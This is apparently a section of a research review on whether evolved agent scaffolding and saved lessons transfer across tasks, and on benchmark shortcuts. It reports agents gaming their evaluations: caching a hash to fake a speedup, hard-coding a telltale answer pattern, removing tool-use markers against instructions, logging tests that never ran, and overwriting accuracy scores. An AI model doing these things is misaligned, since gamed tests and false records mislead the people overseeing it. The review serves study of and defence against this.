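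This longer experiment is the closest Hyperagents comes to the test that could refute premise 1, a comparison with a fresh start given the same computation. But Zhang and colleagues matched the number of rounds rather than the computation, and an evolved agent may make more model calls per round than a fresh one. The comparison also leaves out the original run, which they estimate used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

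The domains are also similar. Reviewing a paper and grading a proof both involve reading a long technical text and choosing one of a few labels, and both are scored by agreement with human judges. Success on these tasks does not show that the same meta agent would help with a very different one, such as booking travel.

### Whether the reviewers' strictness moved too

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether preferences in judging moved along with the useful procedures. Nothing in their main results or appendices compares how harshly graders built by transferred and fresh agents mark the same solutions. (Wang, Zhang and Shao's audit of the released runs looked for tampering with scores and records, which is a different question.)

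The best paper reviewer's instructions include "When in doubt, err on the side of rejection", and the best mathematics grader's instructions include a similar line, "When in doubt, be strict". A transferred meta agent wrote the grader's line, so its strictness could be a habit carried over from reviewing.

However, the grader's strictness has two other good explanations. This grader began as the human-written prompt, which already included an instruction to grade "strictly and rigorously". Strictness also corrected a real fault. On the full benchmark, the human-written version gave full marks to 98 solutions that experts had judged only almost correct, while the evolved grader did this 70 times. A later edit also added an instruction to be more lenient with partial credit, so the grader's instructions did not become stricter in every respect.

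Some of the reviewers' leanings could not have affected mathematics grading. One evolved agent contains code that changes any unclear answer to "reject", but the code runs only when the task's label is "paper_review". A general sentence in the meta agent's instructions would not be restricted to one task. It is unclear from the published description whether the memory file's contents moved with the code.

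A test would be fairly easy to run. Fresh agents build working graders within 200 rounds, so a researcher could give the same borderline solutions to their graders and to those of transferred agents, then compare how often each marks too low or too high. If the transferred agents' graders were consistently harsher, the researcher could delete the notes and rules about rejection and rebuild the graders to see whether that material had caused the harshness.

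### Which lessons help in other coding tasks

Hyperagents moved whole programs, so it reveals little about which parts were useful. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) moved individual memories between six coding benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to repairs in large projects and machine-learning research. For each task, the agent received the three best-matching memories from the other five benchmarks.

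The researchers saved the same experience in four forms. A trajectory is the full record of commands and their outputs. A workflow is a shorter list of the commands that mattered. A summary describes the attempt and explains why it succeeded or failed. An insight is a general lesson that leaves out file names and other details of the task.

The more general the form of memory, the more it helped. With GPT-5-mini and no memory, the agent solved 52.3% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. This rose to 53.4% with trajectories, 53.8% with workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with insights. Insights thus added only about 18 solved tasks out of 491, a total inferred from the scores. The average success rate of a single attempt rose 1.9 points, from 43.5% to 45.4%. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points on the three-attempt measure.

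Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify what the insights contributed in cases where the agent failed without memory and succeeded with it. Most of the gains came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before changing it, making small edits, writing a quick test, and following the rules for submitting an answer. In one case, a lesson about writing short tests, drawn from a set of programming puzzles, helped the agent fix a bug in Django, a large web framework. Knowledge of specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains.

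Reusing earlier work also caused failures. One agent copied a command from an old trajectory, but its version of the software no longer supported one of the command's options, and the program crashed. Another applied a workflow for writing R files to a C++ project and overwrote existing files without checking their structure.

In the most worrying case, the agent used a sound, general lesson to justify a shortcut. It had to train a program to navigate mazes, and one of its memories advised checking that all the necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. The agent cited this memory as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training, and it failed the task. An inspector who read the memory would have found nothing wrong with it.

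### Lessons from long research tasks

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results in tasks that take hours, such as making a program run faster or training a better model. Each of seven models wrote a file of lessons from its best attempt at one task, then used it on other tasks from the same family. Tasks were scored from 0 to 1. Averaged over 19 new tasks, the change in score ranged from a gain of 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a loss of 0.017 for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

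DeepSeek's lessons were about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing bad changes. Without these lessons, 13 of its 57 attempts scored zero, compared with none when it had them. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had learned on an earlier task to save results for reuse. It spent six rounds applying this to a program whose inputs were mostly different each time, so saving the results only added work.

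Gemini carried over a way to raise its score without doing the task. It had recorded "semantic mocking" as a reusable lesson, and one of its next tasks was to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint. Gemini calculated the fingerprint during the warm-up, saved it and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster.

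This is one case, but it is direct evidence that a saved lesson can carry specification gaming to a new task. Gemini's best score in three attempts without the lessons was 0.620 lower, so the model probably did not find this trick reliably by itself. The case also shows that a higher score after transfer does not necessarily mean that anything useful transferred.

### Evolved scaffolding on unfamiliar benchmarks

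Besides saved lessons, scaffolding includes instructions and control code, and Li and colleagues also tested evolved versions of these. Claude Opus 4.8 spent four rounds improving the scaffolding of another model, LongCat-2.0, using three tasks about making computer systems faster. The main changes were to work out what the scoring program rewards, to try a larger redesign when progress stalls, and to protect the best version from late mistakes.

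They then froze the scaffolding and tested it on other tasks. The average score rose by 0.12 on the three original tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same family. When they gave the scaffolding to another model, GPT-5.5, the gain in that family was 0.03. There was no clear gain on unrelated families. The gains were presumably smaller outside the original tasks in part because of the kind of overfitting that Ding and colleagues set out to measure.

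The result suggests that a rule's wording is an unreliable guide to how generally it applies. "Protect the best version" helps in a new domain only if agents there tend to lose good work, even though it sounds useful almost anywhere. Li and colleagues suggest that evolving the scaffolding on more varied tasks would produce wider gains.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) used the same model to solve tasks and rewrite its own scaffolding, which began as 49 lines of code. Each of the five rounds used 60 new tasks from five very different benchmarks, including command-line work, office documents and banking customer service. Every version that ran without errors replaced the previous one, whether or not it scored better.

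On held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks, the two stronger models gained about 5 points. On five other benchmarks that weren't used to develop it, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffolding raised the average score by 12.47 points, from 58.46 to 70.93. It performed about as well there as Codex, the scaffolding that OpenAI's engineers wrote for the company's models.

Nearly all of the improvement came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, in which the agent searches a large collection of documents. A broad search could return tens of millions of characters, more than the model could accept, and the starting scaffolding crashed when this happened. The evolved version truncated long outputs. It answered 57 of the 65 questions on which the original had crashed, and the benchmark score rose from 34 to 90. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.58 points, which is statistically indistinguishable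 from zero.

So a very general repair transferred, and how much it helped depended on how often the new tasks triggered the fault. Xu also found that the share of wrong answers did not fall for any model that improved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. GLM-5.3 was an exception, since more than half of its gain came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly.

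Self-written scaffolding can also hurt performance outside the tasks that prompted it. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna added code that deleted old messages when a conversation grew long. In customer-service tasks, the code deleted the customer's requests, so the agent kept searching for information it no longer had. Luna misread the longer runs as useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its final score was 9.23 points below that of the original 49 lines.

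GPT-5.6 Sol made a smaller mistake of the same type. After two more rounds on a new benchmark, one of its rules made a category of older tasks impossible. The system had rerun 20 older tasks in that round to catch such problems, but none belonged to that category.

None of Xu's four models built a memory or a library of skills, although the instructions mentioned both as possibilities. This may be because the system already gave the proposer a file of notes to pass from one round to the next. Whatever the reason, not every self-improving agent will invent memory tools like those in Hyperagents.

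### Luck and the order of tasks

Gains of a few points are hard to interpret if results vary that much between runs of the same experiment. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) reran two published methods on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks. ReasoningBank saves more general insights from successes and failures.

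They ran each method three times and compared it with an agent that had no memory. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. This is probably because chance events accumulate. An agent that happens to fail an early task saves a different lesson from one that succeeds, and that lesson affects later tasks.

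The order of tasks made a larger difference. The WebArena benchmark usually begins with easier tasks. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, from 54.8% to 56.3%, which was not statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse than with no memory.

One possible cause, based on the saved memories, is that the agents repeatedly advised themselves to use an API, a channel through which programs exchange data directly. That is sensible advice in general, but these agents could act only through a web browser. Giving the memory writer a clearer description of the environment, feedback from that environment and detailed marking criteria recovered 31% of the loss, so most of the loss remains unexplained.

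These experiments stayed within a domain, but they affect how much confidence the transfer results deserve. Hyperagents' gain over 50 rounds is far too large to be this kind of noise. The gain of 1.9 points per attempt in Memory Transfer Learning could be, although Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of task order by collecting all the memories before testing began. Two agents with the same weights and the same tasks can end up with different memories just because the tasks arrived in a different order, so an auditor who inspects one agent's memory may learn little about the other's.

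### General procedure or domain detail

General procedure transfers better than domain detail, and two controlled comparisons support this in addition to the examples. Kim and colleagues asked a model to guess which task each memory had come from. Memories whose source was hardest to guess led to a success rate of 53.4%, against 52.3% for the easiest. The difference is small, but it cannot be due to format, because all the memories were written as insights. Li and colleagues found that all three models they tested did better with a written list of lessons than with access to the complete files from the earlier task.

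Kim and colleagues also offer a mathematical account. They treat a memory as the sum of a general part g and a domain-specific part s, and define its level of abstraction as

A = |g|² / (|g|² + |s|²).

The proof assumes that a memory has a fixed capacity and that its domain-specific detail, s, acts as noise in any new domain. It concludes that the expected benefit rises with A. The proof adds little evidence, since assuming that domain detail is noise nearly assumes the conclusion. It also omits cases where a general rule, such as advice to use an API, is wrong for the new setting.

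Which model wrote a lesson also matters. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on three of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 51.5% of attempts without memory, 52.8% with lessons written by Qwen3-Coder and 54.3% with its own. Li and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 benefited from its own lessons but not from LongCat's. Even general procedures seem to suit some models better than others.

Premise 1 is therefore true in a limited form. Self-written scaffolding can give an agent a large head start on a new job, and general repairs and checking routines can help well outside the tasks that produced them. The gains are usually small, though, and may disappear across unrelated kinds of work. They still give people a reason to reuse scaffolding, which the rest of the argument depends on.

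It also suggests where to look for unintended preferences. A table of tomato locations is unlikely to matter in a new domain, but a default such as "when in doubt, be strict" has the same general form as the lessons that transfer best. Apart from Gemini's trick with the timed test, these experiments measured whether scaffolding made agents more successful, not whether it changed what they tended to choose.

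## Benchmark shortcuts written into scaffolding

Premise 2 is that selecting scaffolding by its score also selects features that nobody intended. An experimenter can test this for a particular shortcut by switching it off and rerunning the same tasks. If the score falls, the shortcut was helping that version win. Ding and colleagues based a method called Harness-Delta Attribution on this idea and applied it to 25 combinations of optimizer, benchmark and executor model.

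### Splitting a gain into three parts

The method compares four scores on the same tasks. Two belong to the starting scaffolding H₀ and the evolved scaffolding Ĥ. The other two belong to versions that the experimenters build for comparison:

- H_scaled is the starting scaffolding with as much computation as the evolved version uses. If Ĥ calls the model ten times per task, H_scaled runs H₀ ten times and combines the answers, for example by majority vote.
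- H_neutral is the evolved scaffolding with its known shortcuts switched off and everything else left alone.

The total gain, S(Ĥ) − S(H₀), is then the sum of three parts:

O = S(Ĥ) − S(H_neutral), the part due to overfitting

T = S(H_scaled) − S(H₀), the part due to extra computation, or test-time scaling

G = S(H_neutral) − S(H_scaled), the remainder

An AI agent searches the evolved code, prompts and execution records for shortcuts, and a person reviews its findings and how it matched the computation. The agent may miss shortcuts, so O is a lower bound on overfitting and G is an upper bound on improvement that would generalize.

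On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Meta-Harness raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 27.1 percentage points. Ding and colleagues attribute 23% of this gain (about 6.2 points) to overfitting and another 23% to extra computation, which leaves 54% (about 14.6 points). The search set had 48 tasks, so these shares correspond to three, three and seven extra tasks solved.

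The overfitting came from a rule about patch size. Successful fixes in the search set were mostly short, so the scaffolding warned the model to trim any patch that added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8. The evolved version also made 1.44 times as many model calls, so the experimenters gave the starting version three attempts at each task instead of two to match. The evolved version also includes a sensible repair that tells the model when an editing command has failed to change any file.

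Four of the 25 gains were too small to distinguish from chance. In the other 21 cases, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for improvements that might generalize. But these averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Averaging the 21 published results separately for each benchmark gives:

| Benchmark | Results | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
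|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative association) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

CREATE rewards long lists of varied answers, so calling the model more often is an easy way to score well. ALFWorld and LiveMath, which account for 13 of the 21 results, have strong regularities that a proposer can exploit. A study with more software tasks would probably have found much less overfitting on average.

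### The same shortcut in code, a skill and a prompt

The clearest shortcut is in LiveMath. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that "a stronger result can be proven". Whenever this option appears, it is the right answer.

All three optimizers in the study found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that checks for the phrase and returns that option without calling the model. SkillOpt wrote a skill instructing the model to treat the option as its "working default". Agentic Harness Engineering added an instruction about it to the system prompt. In that case, Claude Opus 4.8 was both proposer and executor, so it wrote the shortcut for itself. Ding and colleagues attribute the entire 48.6-point gain there to overfitting.

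The other two optimizers also used Opus 4.8 as the proposer, so their agreement may partly reflect that model's tendencies. This is still good evidence for premise 2. Nobody wanted a rule that picks an answer by its wording, but the rule was kept because it raised the score.

The shortcut also works on the held-out questions. The telltale option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is correct every time. With the scaffolding that Meta-Harness evolved for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the agent answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, or 31%. Its overall score of about 60% is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

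The ALFWorld program that stopped calling its language model reached 100% on the search set and completed 93.3% of 120 held-out games. Many of the held-out games involved rooms or types of task that Ding and colleagues had kept out of the search set. For example, none of the search games required the agent to cool anything, yet the program contained steps for cooling objects in the fridge. Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer wrote prior knowledge of this popular benchmark into the code. If so, part of the program's content came from the proposer's weights, although the program was selected for its score.

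Held-out tasks exposed many other weak gains. Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8. In 4 cases, the evolved scaffolding did worse than the original. Two of those losses were on SWE-bench, where the analysis had found no overfitting or extra computation. This illustrates why the remainder is only an upper bound.

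A common safeguard is to choose the final version by its score on separate validation tasks. Across 16 Meta-Harness runs, this improved the held-out score in 10 and lowered it in 6. This safeguard cannot remove a shortcut like the one in LiveMath, because the validation questions contain the same telltale option.

### Changing the benchmark instead of the tasks

Whether a rule counts as overfitting is partly a matter of judgement. Cooling food in a fridge, for example, works in real kitchens as well as in the simulator. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, propose asking whether the task requires the information that the rule uses. An agent that writes "Answer: X" so that the scoring program can read its reply is adapting to the task, while one that prefers option C because it is often correct is using a shortcut. By this standard, the fridge recipe looks more like adaptation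 than Ding and colleagues' label suggests, but the LiveMath rule is plainly a shortcut.

Some shortcuts apply to a single task, such as code that recognizes a question's identification number and opens the right document. Testing on held-out tasks exposes these shortcuts because they fail there. A benchmark-wide shortcut, like the LiveMath rule, relies on how the benchmark presents all its tasks, including file names, page layout and the order of search results. It still works on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, so testing on those tasks doesn't reveal it.

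Zhu and colleagues give an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In the released text files, 95.2% of the statements that give units, such as "in thousands of dollars", come directly before a table, ignoring blank lines. An agent could learn to look just above a table for its units. That would work on new questions from the same files but might fail if someone converted the documents to text differently.

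The remedy is to keep the tasks and change their presentation. Let R be the score on the released benchmark and R′ the score after the change. For an evolved scaffolding H and a starting scaffolding H₀:

gain on the released benchmark = R(H) − R(H₀)

gain after the change = R′(H) − R′(H₀)

lost gain = gain on the released benchmark − gain after the change

The comparison with H₀ accounts for the fact that a new format may make the tasks harder. If scores drop by 5 points with both scaffoldings, the lost gain is zero. A positive lost gain means the evolved scaffolding's advantage depended on the old format.

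Nobody can list every regularity in advance, so Zhu and colleagues built a system, CHASE, that searches for them during evolution. On OfficeQA, each round goes like this:

1. The proposer edits the scaffolding to raise its score on one set of tasks.
2. A second coding agent, the Challenger, suggests eight changes to the presentation that might remove the gain.
3. Automatic checks reject any change that alters the questions, answers, available information, tools or scoring. The system tries two of the remaining changes on a second set of tasks and picks the one with the larger lost gain.
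4. The system measures that change again on fresh tasks. If the lost gain is at least 7.5 points, the change joins a permanent archive.
5. From then on, the system accepts only scaffolding that loses no more than 5 points of its gain under any change in the archive.

After the last round, the researchers test the chosen version once on tasks that they have kept sealed.

### How much of the gain disappears

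In the first OfficeQA round, the proposer told the model to "keep an explicit unit for every operand". The new scaffolding scored 8.16 points higher than the original on 49 questions. When the search tool returned the same text in a different format, the gain became a loss of 5.10 points. The Challenger had guessed that the agent relied on the usual position of units and notes, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a conjecture.

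The 76 sealed questions do not show the same effect. HarnessEvolve, an optimizer with no Challenger, produced scaffolding that scored 1.3 points higher than the original in the released format and 2.6 points higher in the new one. Both scores fell in the new format, but the original's fell further.

The evidence is stronger on Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks in which the researchers planted the shortcuts and so could remove them. With the shortcuts removed, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 11.70 points to 3.04. The 95% confidence interval for the lost gain is 2.40 to 14.90 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two other ordinary optimizers, Meta-Harness and HarnessCompass, showed no significant loss, so selection by score does not always favour such shortcuts.

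On Syn-Ledger, even the starting scaffolding's score fell from 81.89% to 15.22% when the researchers removed the planted shortcuts. Most of the agent's reliance on them therefore predated any evolution, which is a reason to test the original agent as well as the evolved one.

Zhu and colleagues also tested coding agents on SWE-Bench Pro. Their change put tags around the description of each problem and reversed the order of the fields in the output of each command. It left all the information in place. The results on the sealed tasks were:

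| Scaffolding | Released score | Score after change | Released gain | Gain after change | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 56.19% | 57.14% | – | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 64.76% | 60.95% | 8.57 | 3.81 | 4.76 |
| CHASE | 67.62% | 67.62% | 11.43 | 10.48 | 0.95 |

After the change, HarnessEvolve lost more than half its gain over the starting version, while CHASE kept nearly all of its own. But each score comes from only 105 runs (five on each of 21 tasks), so one run is worth 0.95 points. HarnessEvolve's loss amounts to five runs, because it succeeded four fewer times after the change and the starting version succeeded once more. CHASE's entire loss comes from that one extra success by the starting version. The confidence intervals for the differences between CHASE's and HarnessEvolve's scores include zero.

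The development data are another reason for caution. The same change cut an earlier CHASE version's gain by 16 points on one set of ten tasks, from +8 to −8, and raised it by 16 points on a different ten. A real dependence on field order should not reverse direction like this, so much of the effect may be chance.

Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee about how much gain survives when every shortcut is gone, but it needs far more data. In the simplest case, one change in the archive removes all the shortcuts. The true gain is then at least the smallest measured gain minus

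√(2 ln(4m/α) / n),

with probability at least 1 − α/2, where m is the number of versions of the benchmark in the archive and n is the number of tasks. For two versions, 21 tasks and 95% confidence, this margin is about 65 points, which is far too wide to support a gain of 10. Reducing it to 10 points would take nearly 900 tasks.

Even a reliable loss would not prove that the scaffolding contained a shortcut, because a reasonable edit can also be fragile, for instance if it reads a field by position instead of name. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe a positive lost gain as sensitivity to the change. They say that calling it a shortcut also requires knowing which features of the format users can count on.

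### Search tasks copied into the code

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe cruder shortcuts. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine as a comparison method on SecRepoBench, where an agent completes C or C++ code that must work and resist a known attack. The system repeatedly produced agents that assumed new tasks would have the same bugs as the search tasks. One agent treated every bug as a read past the end of a block of memory while decoding UTF-8 text. Another included a list of fixes that only made sense for writes past the end of a block. The system kept these guesses because they were right often enough on the search tasks.

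The selected agent's attack resistance was 20.0 points higher than the original's on the 30 search tasks. On 30 tasks with unfamiliar types of crash, it showed no security gain. Harmony Harness, the paper's own system, gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 on the unfamiliar ones.

Yu and colleagues credit this partly to a step that looks for benchmark-specific material and either rewrites it in general terms or stores it separately. They blame the hard-coded bug types for the other system's failure to transfer. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a rerun without those assumptions, as in Ding and colleagues' method.

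In another experiment, the proposer could read the scoring program's raw error messages, and the system accepted any new version that did not lower the share of working code. The agent's code received a perfect score for both function and security on the 30 search tasks, but the researchers inspected it and found that it was not secure. The agent could not edit the scoring files, so this was specification gaming, not a falsified score.

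A single edit can also contain both a shortcut and a real improvement. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes an edit that raised an agent's accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, from 74.8% to 79.6%. The edit improved how the agent found information, which explained most of the newly solved tasks, but the agent passed some tasks by exploiting regularities in the format that the scoring program checked. This wasn't visible in the overall score, but analysis of the execution records exposed it one round later. Rejecting the original edit would have discarded a useful repair, and a further edit instead limited the new tool to answers that the agent could check with a second search.

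Some of these rules are much easier to find than others. To test an automatic reviewer, Yu and colleagues designed artificial shortcuts in three grades of difficulty. The easiest contain a giveaway such as a task's name. The next grade has no such giveaway but depends on something like a retry limit tuned to the search set. The hardest are policies that sound sensible in general but hold only for the search tasks. The set also includes harmless controls, such as a general tool with the benchmark's name in its title, because a reviewer that rejects everything suspicious would also reject useful work.

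### What happens when the scaffolding moves

A shortcut that no longer raises the score may still change what the agent does. It supports premise 3 only if it does, because that premise requires carried-over features to affect behaviour on new tasks.

Many of the shortcuts would have no effect on a different benchmark, which counts against carryover. For example, code that searches for LiveMath's telltale phrase does nothing on questions that lack it. In one direct test, Zhu and colleagues took finished scaffolding from OfficeQA, which uses Treasury documents, and ran it with a different model on 150 questions about company filings. The changes made on OfficeQA had almost no effect on the score. The starting version and the CHASE version both scored 73.20%, and HarnessEvolve's version scored 72.53%.

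In other cases, the scaffolding remains active and does harm. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran Meta-Harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then moved the evolved scaffolding to DeepSWE, a different set of 113 software tasks. The success rate there fell from 73.2% with the original scaffolding to 69.0% with the evolved one. The evolved scaffolding gained 12.7 points by solving tasks the original had failed, but lost 16.8 by failing tasks the original had solved.

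Xia and colleagues express this balance as

change in score = (1 − p) × r − p × q,

where p is the original success rate, r is the share of failures that the new scaffolding rescues, and q is the share of successes that it spoils. Here p is 0.732, r is about 0.47 and q is about 0.23. Because the original agent already solved most tasks, spoiling just 17% of its successes would have cancelled all the rescues. The better an agent is to begin with, the more damage an inappropriate habit can do.

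Some tasks would change from success to failure on any rerun, so the new scaffolding didn't cause all of the 16.8-point drop. The part it did cause may not be due to a shortcut, since a sound rule can also fail in a new setting. On the same test, two other optimizers left the score roughly unchanged, and Xia and colleagues' method raised it by 3.2 points. But when their method used 25 or 50 source tasks instead of 100, it lowered the score by 3.2 and 2.4 points respectively. This fits the idea that a small search set encourages rules that suit only the tasks in it.

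Yu and colleagues also found lower scores when they moved Meta-Harness scaffolding between two security benchmarks. The share of tasks with working, secure code fell from 42.9% to 39.3% in one direction and from 46.7% to 36.7% in the other. Each benchmark set has about 30 tasks, so these drops amount to roughly one task and three tasks.

A shortcut can keep raising scores on a new benchmark that shares the convention it exploits. In SWE-bench Verified, some copies of the software projects included changes made after the bug report, so an agent could find the official fix by listing the project's full history. A habit of checking the history first would raise scores on held-out tasks and other benchmarks with the same leak, but it would not help in ordinary work, where the fix does not exist yet.

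So the evidence supports premise 2 for shortcuts but only partly supports premise 3. The shortcuts most likely to carry over have general triggers, such as patch size, or exploit conventions that many benchmarks share.

### Whether a shortcut can become a preference

The patch-size rule in the scaffolding for Qwen3-4B is the best candidate for a preference. Its warning mentions SWE-bench, but the code shows it for any patch that exceeds the limits, whatever the project. Nobody asked for an agent that favours small changes, and some bugs need large ones.

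The test for a preference would first give the agent bugs that have both a short fix and a long fix that pass, then bugs for which only the long fix passes. If the rule made the agent keep trimming its patches even after it saw the tests fail, the rule would have produced an implicit preference.

The evidence that the LiveMath shortcut offers about hidden objectives depends on whether it is stored in code or in the skill document. The code version would keep choosing the telltale option even if that option became wrong. This would show only that the code is rigid, because when the phrase is present, it never calls the model and receives no feedback. The skill document tells the model that the option usually beats a concrete answer that is "true but improvable". A model that read this before another multiple-choice test might lean toward any option that hints at a stronger claim, but the experiments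 did not test for this.

An agent with a hidden objective would find another route when someone blocked its shortcut, and none of the results shows an agent doing this. The evolution loop does behave this way, since CHASE's proposer looks for another source of gain when the archive rules one out. But the loop's objective is the score, which people chose openly. The loop also stays behind when a finished file of rules is moved to a new task. A hyperagent is a harder case because its proposer moves too, and will keep looking for ways to raise whatever score it is given next.

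## Self-improving agents that alter their own scores and records

An agent can log scores and check its own work in almost any task, so these habits are the most likely to carry over from one task to another. They also pose a special problem for premise 2. An edit that changes how an agent measures or records its work can raise its score without making it better at the work, and an evolution loop that selects edits by score will keep it.

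### How a false record spreads

A false score does harm beyond the single task that a bad answer would affect, because it stays in the archive and influences which versions the system builds on and what the next proposer tries to change.

Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues used to choose parents in Hyperagents, a false score can raise a version's chance of being chosen. Suppose the three best versions each score 0.6 and have no children yet, so each gets a weight of 0.50. If a new version is no better but has a false score of 1.0, it gets a weight of 0.94. The false score also raises the average that the rule uses for comparison, so the weights of the other three fall to 0.21. The new version is then more than four times as likely as any of them to become a parent.

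Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, found extreme false scores in programs that agents wrote for a geometry problem, rather than in scaffolding. The programs had to pack 26 circles into a square and were scored on the sum of the circles' radii. The best genuine solutions score about 2.636, but without screening, some programs exploited flaws in the scoring function and received scores above 10 billion. When a second agent screened the programs, it rejected 7.8% or 16.6% of the stronger model's, depending on the setup, and none of the weaker model's.

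Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless, but this did not happen in their runs. With the impossible scores excluded, the stronger model's unscreened runs still reached 2.63599, the same as its best screened result. The search may have avoided the problem because it took 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring programs.

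The clearest evidence that records steer an agent's development comes from an experiment that involved no falsification. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models speed up small programs that check permissions before they act. One way to do this is to save the result of a check instead of repeating it. The researchers then introduced a new way of withdrawing permission. Some of the faster programs did not detect it and kept acting without permission.

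The archives still held the old scores, which ranked these programs highly. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one. When the researchers updated the scores and continued from the same point for the same number of edits, no run ended with a program that was unsafe on the original tests. On a separate set of tests, three runs ended with an unsafe program, compared with 25 under the old scores. Since the two versions of each run started out identical, the outdated records must have kept the unsafe programs in use.

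An agent can also act on a false record that it wrote itself. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the system's co-developer Sakana AI, describes an agent that wrote a log showing passing results for tests it had never run. The model later read the log as part of its input, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

### A perfect score without a fix

Zhang and colleagues tried to get the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from imitating tool calls. When the prompt grew very long, the model tended to write an imaginary command and its result as plain text instead of running the command. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 2 points per task for avoiding imitation and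 using real tools throughout, and its score was the average over three tasks.

Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. One scored 1.67 and reduced the fault, in part by removing imaginary tool calls from the model's output. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but the fault remained. Despite instructions not to change the markers, it had removed them from its records.

This is a clear case of premise 2, because an agent that had disabled the measurement scored higher than one that had partly solved the problem. It does not show that the agent intended to cheat. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", as a programmer might describe ordinary tidying up. However, the researchers had hidden the scoring function from the agents, and such cases were more frequent when they left it visible. This suggests that some agents use its details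 when they can see them.

### What counts as scaffolding tampering

The missing markers are an example of scaffolding tampering, an edit that makes results look better, or breaks an integrity rule, without improving the agent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, gives as its simplest example a large and mostly harmless change containing two lines that replace the agent's measured accuracy with 1.0 just before saving it.

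They classify each case by what the affected code does and by which rule the edit breaks. The code can have five functional roles:

- Execution: setting up and running a version of the agent.
- Evaluation: turning its output into scores or judgements.
- Selection: deciding which versions to keep, reject or build on.
- Recording: saving versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation: passing versions, records or memories to a later round.

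The rules are seven obligations, each of which states a condition that must hold:

- Measurement validity: a measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it.
- Representational fidelity: a record matches what happened.
- Procedural integrity: calculations and decisions follow the procedure that governs them.
- Authorization and access boundaries: actions stay within permitted limits.
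- Protected artifact and state integrity: protected files and data remain intact.
- Provenance and source attribution: each item carries the right source, run and version.
- Required-set completeness: nothing required is missing, such as the failed tests in an average.

Replacing a measured accuracy with 1.0 is a recording edit that misreports what was measured. Removing the markers is harder to classify because it changed a record but also damaged a protected feature and made the score invalid.

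Neither label depends on why the model made the edit or whether the edit helped its score, so an auditor can apply them by comparing the code alone before and after the change. A finding may therefore be an ordinary bug. A log that loses failed runs through a programming mistake breaks the completeness rule just as much as one written to hide them.

### Testing auditors with planted edits

Real changes come without verified labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits with known labels. They started from recorded changes in Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. For each change, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits. One edit in each pair breaks a chosen obligation, and the other does the same apparent job in the same place without breaking it. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor cannot succeed just by recognizing its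 style.

In the easier test, which has 1,765 samples, the auditor sees the whole change and judges one marked edit. In the harder test, which has 1,801, it must find the tampering itself. Wang and colleagues tried ten auditors, including these five:

| Auditor | Accuracy on marked edits | Tampering edits found | Harmless planted edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
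| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

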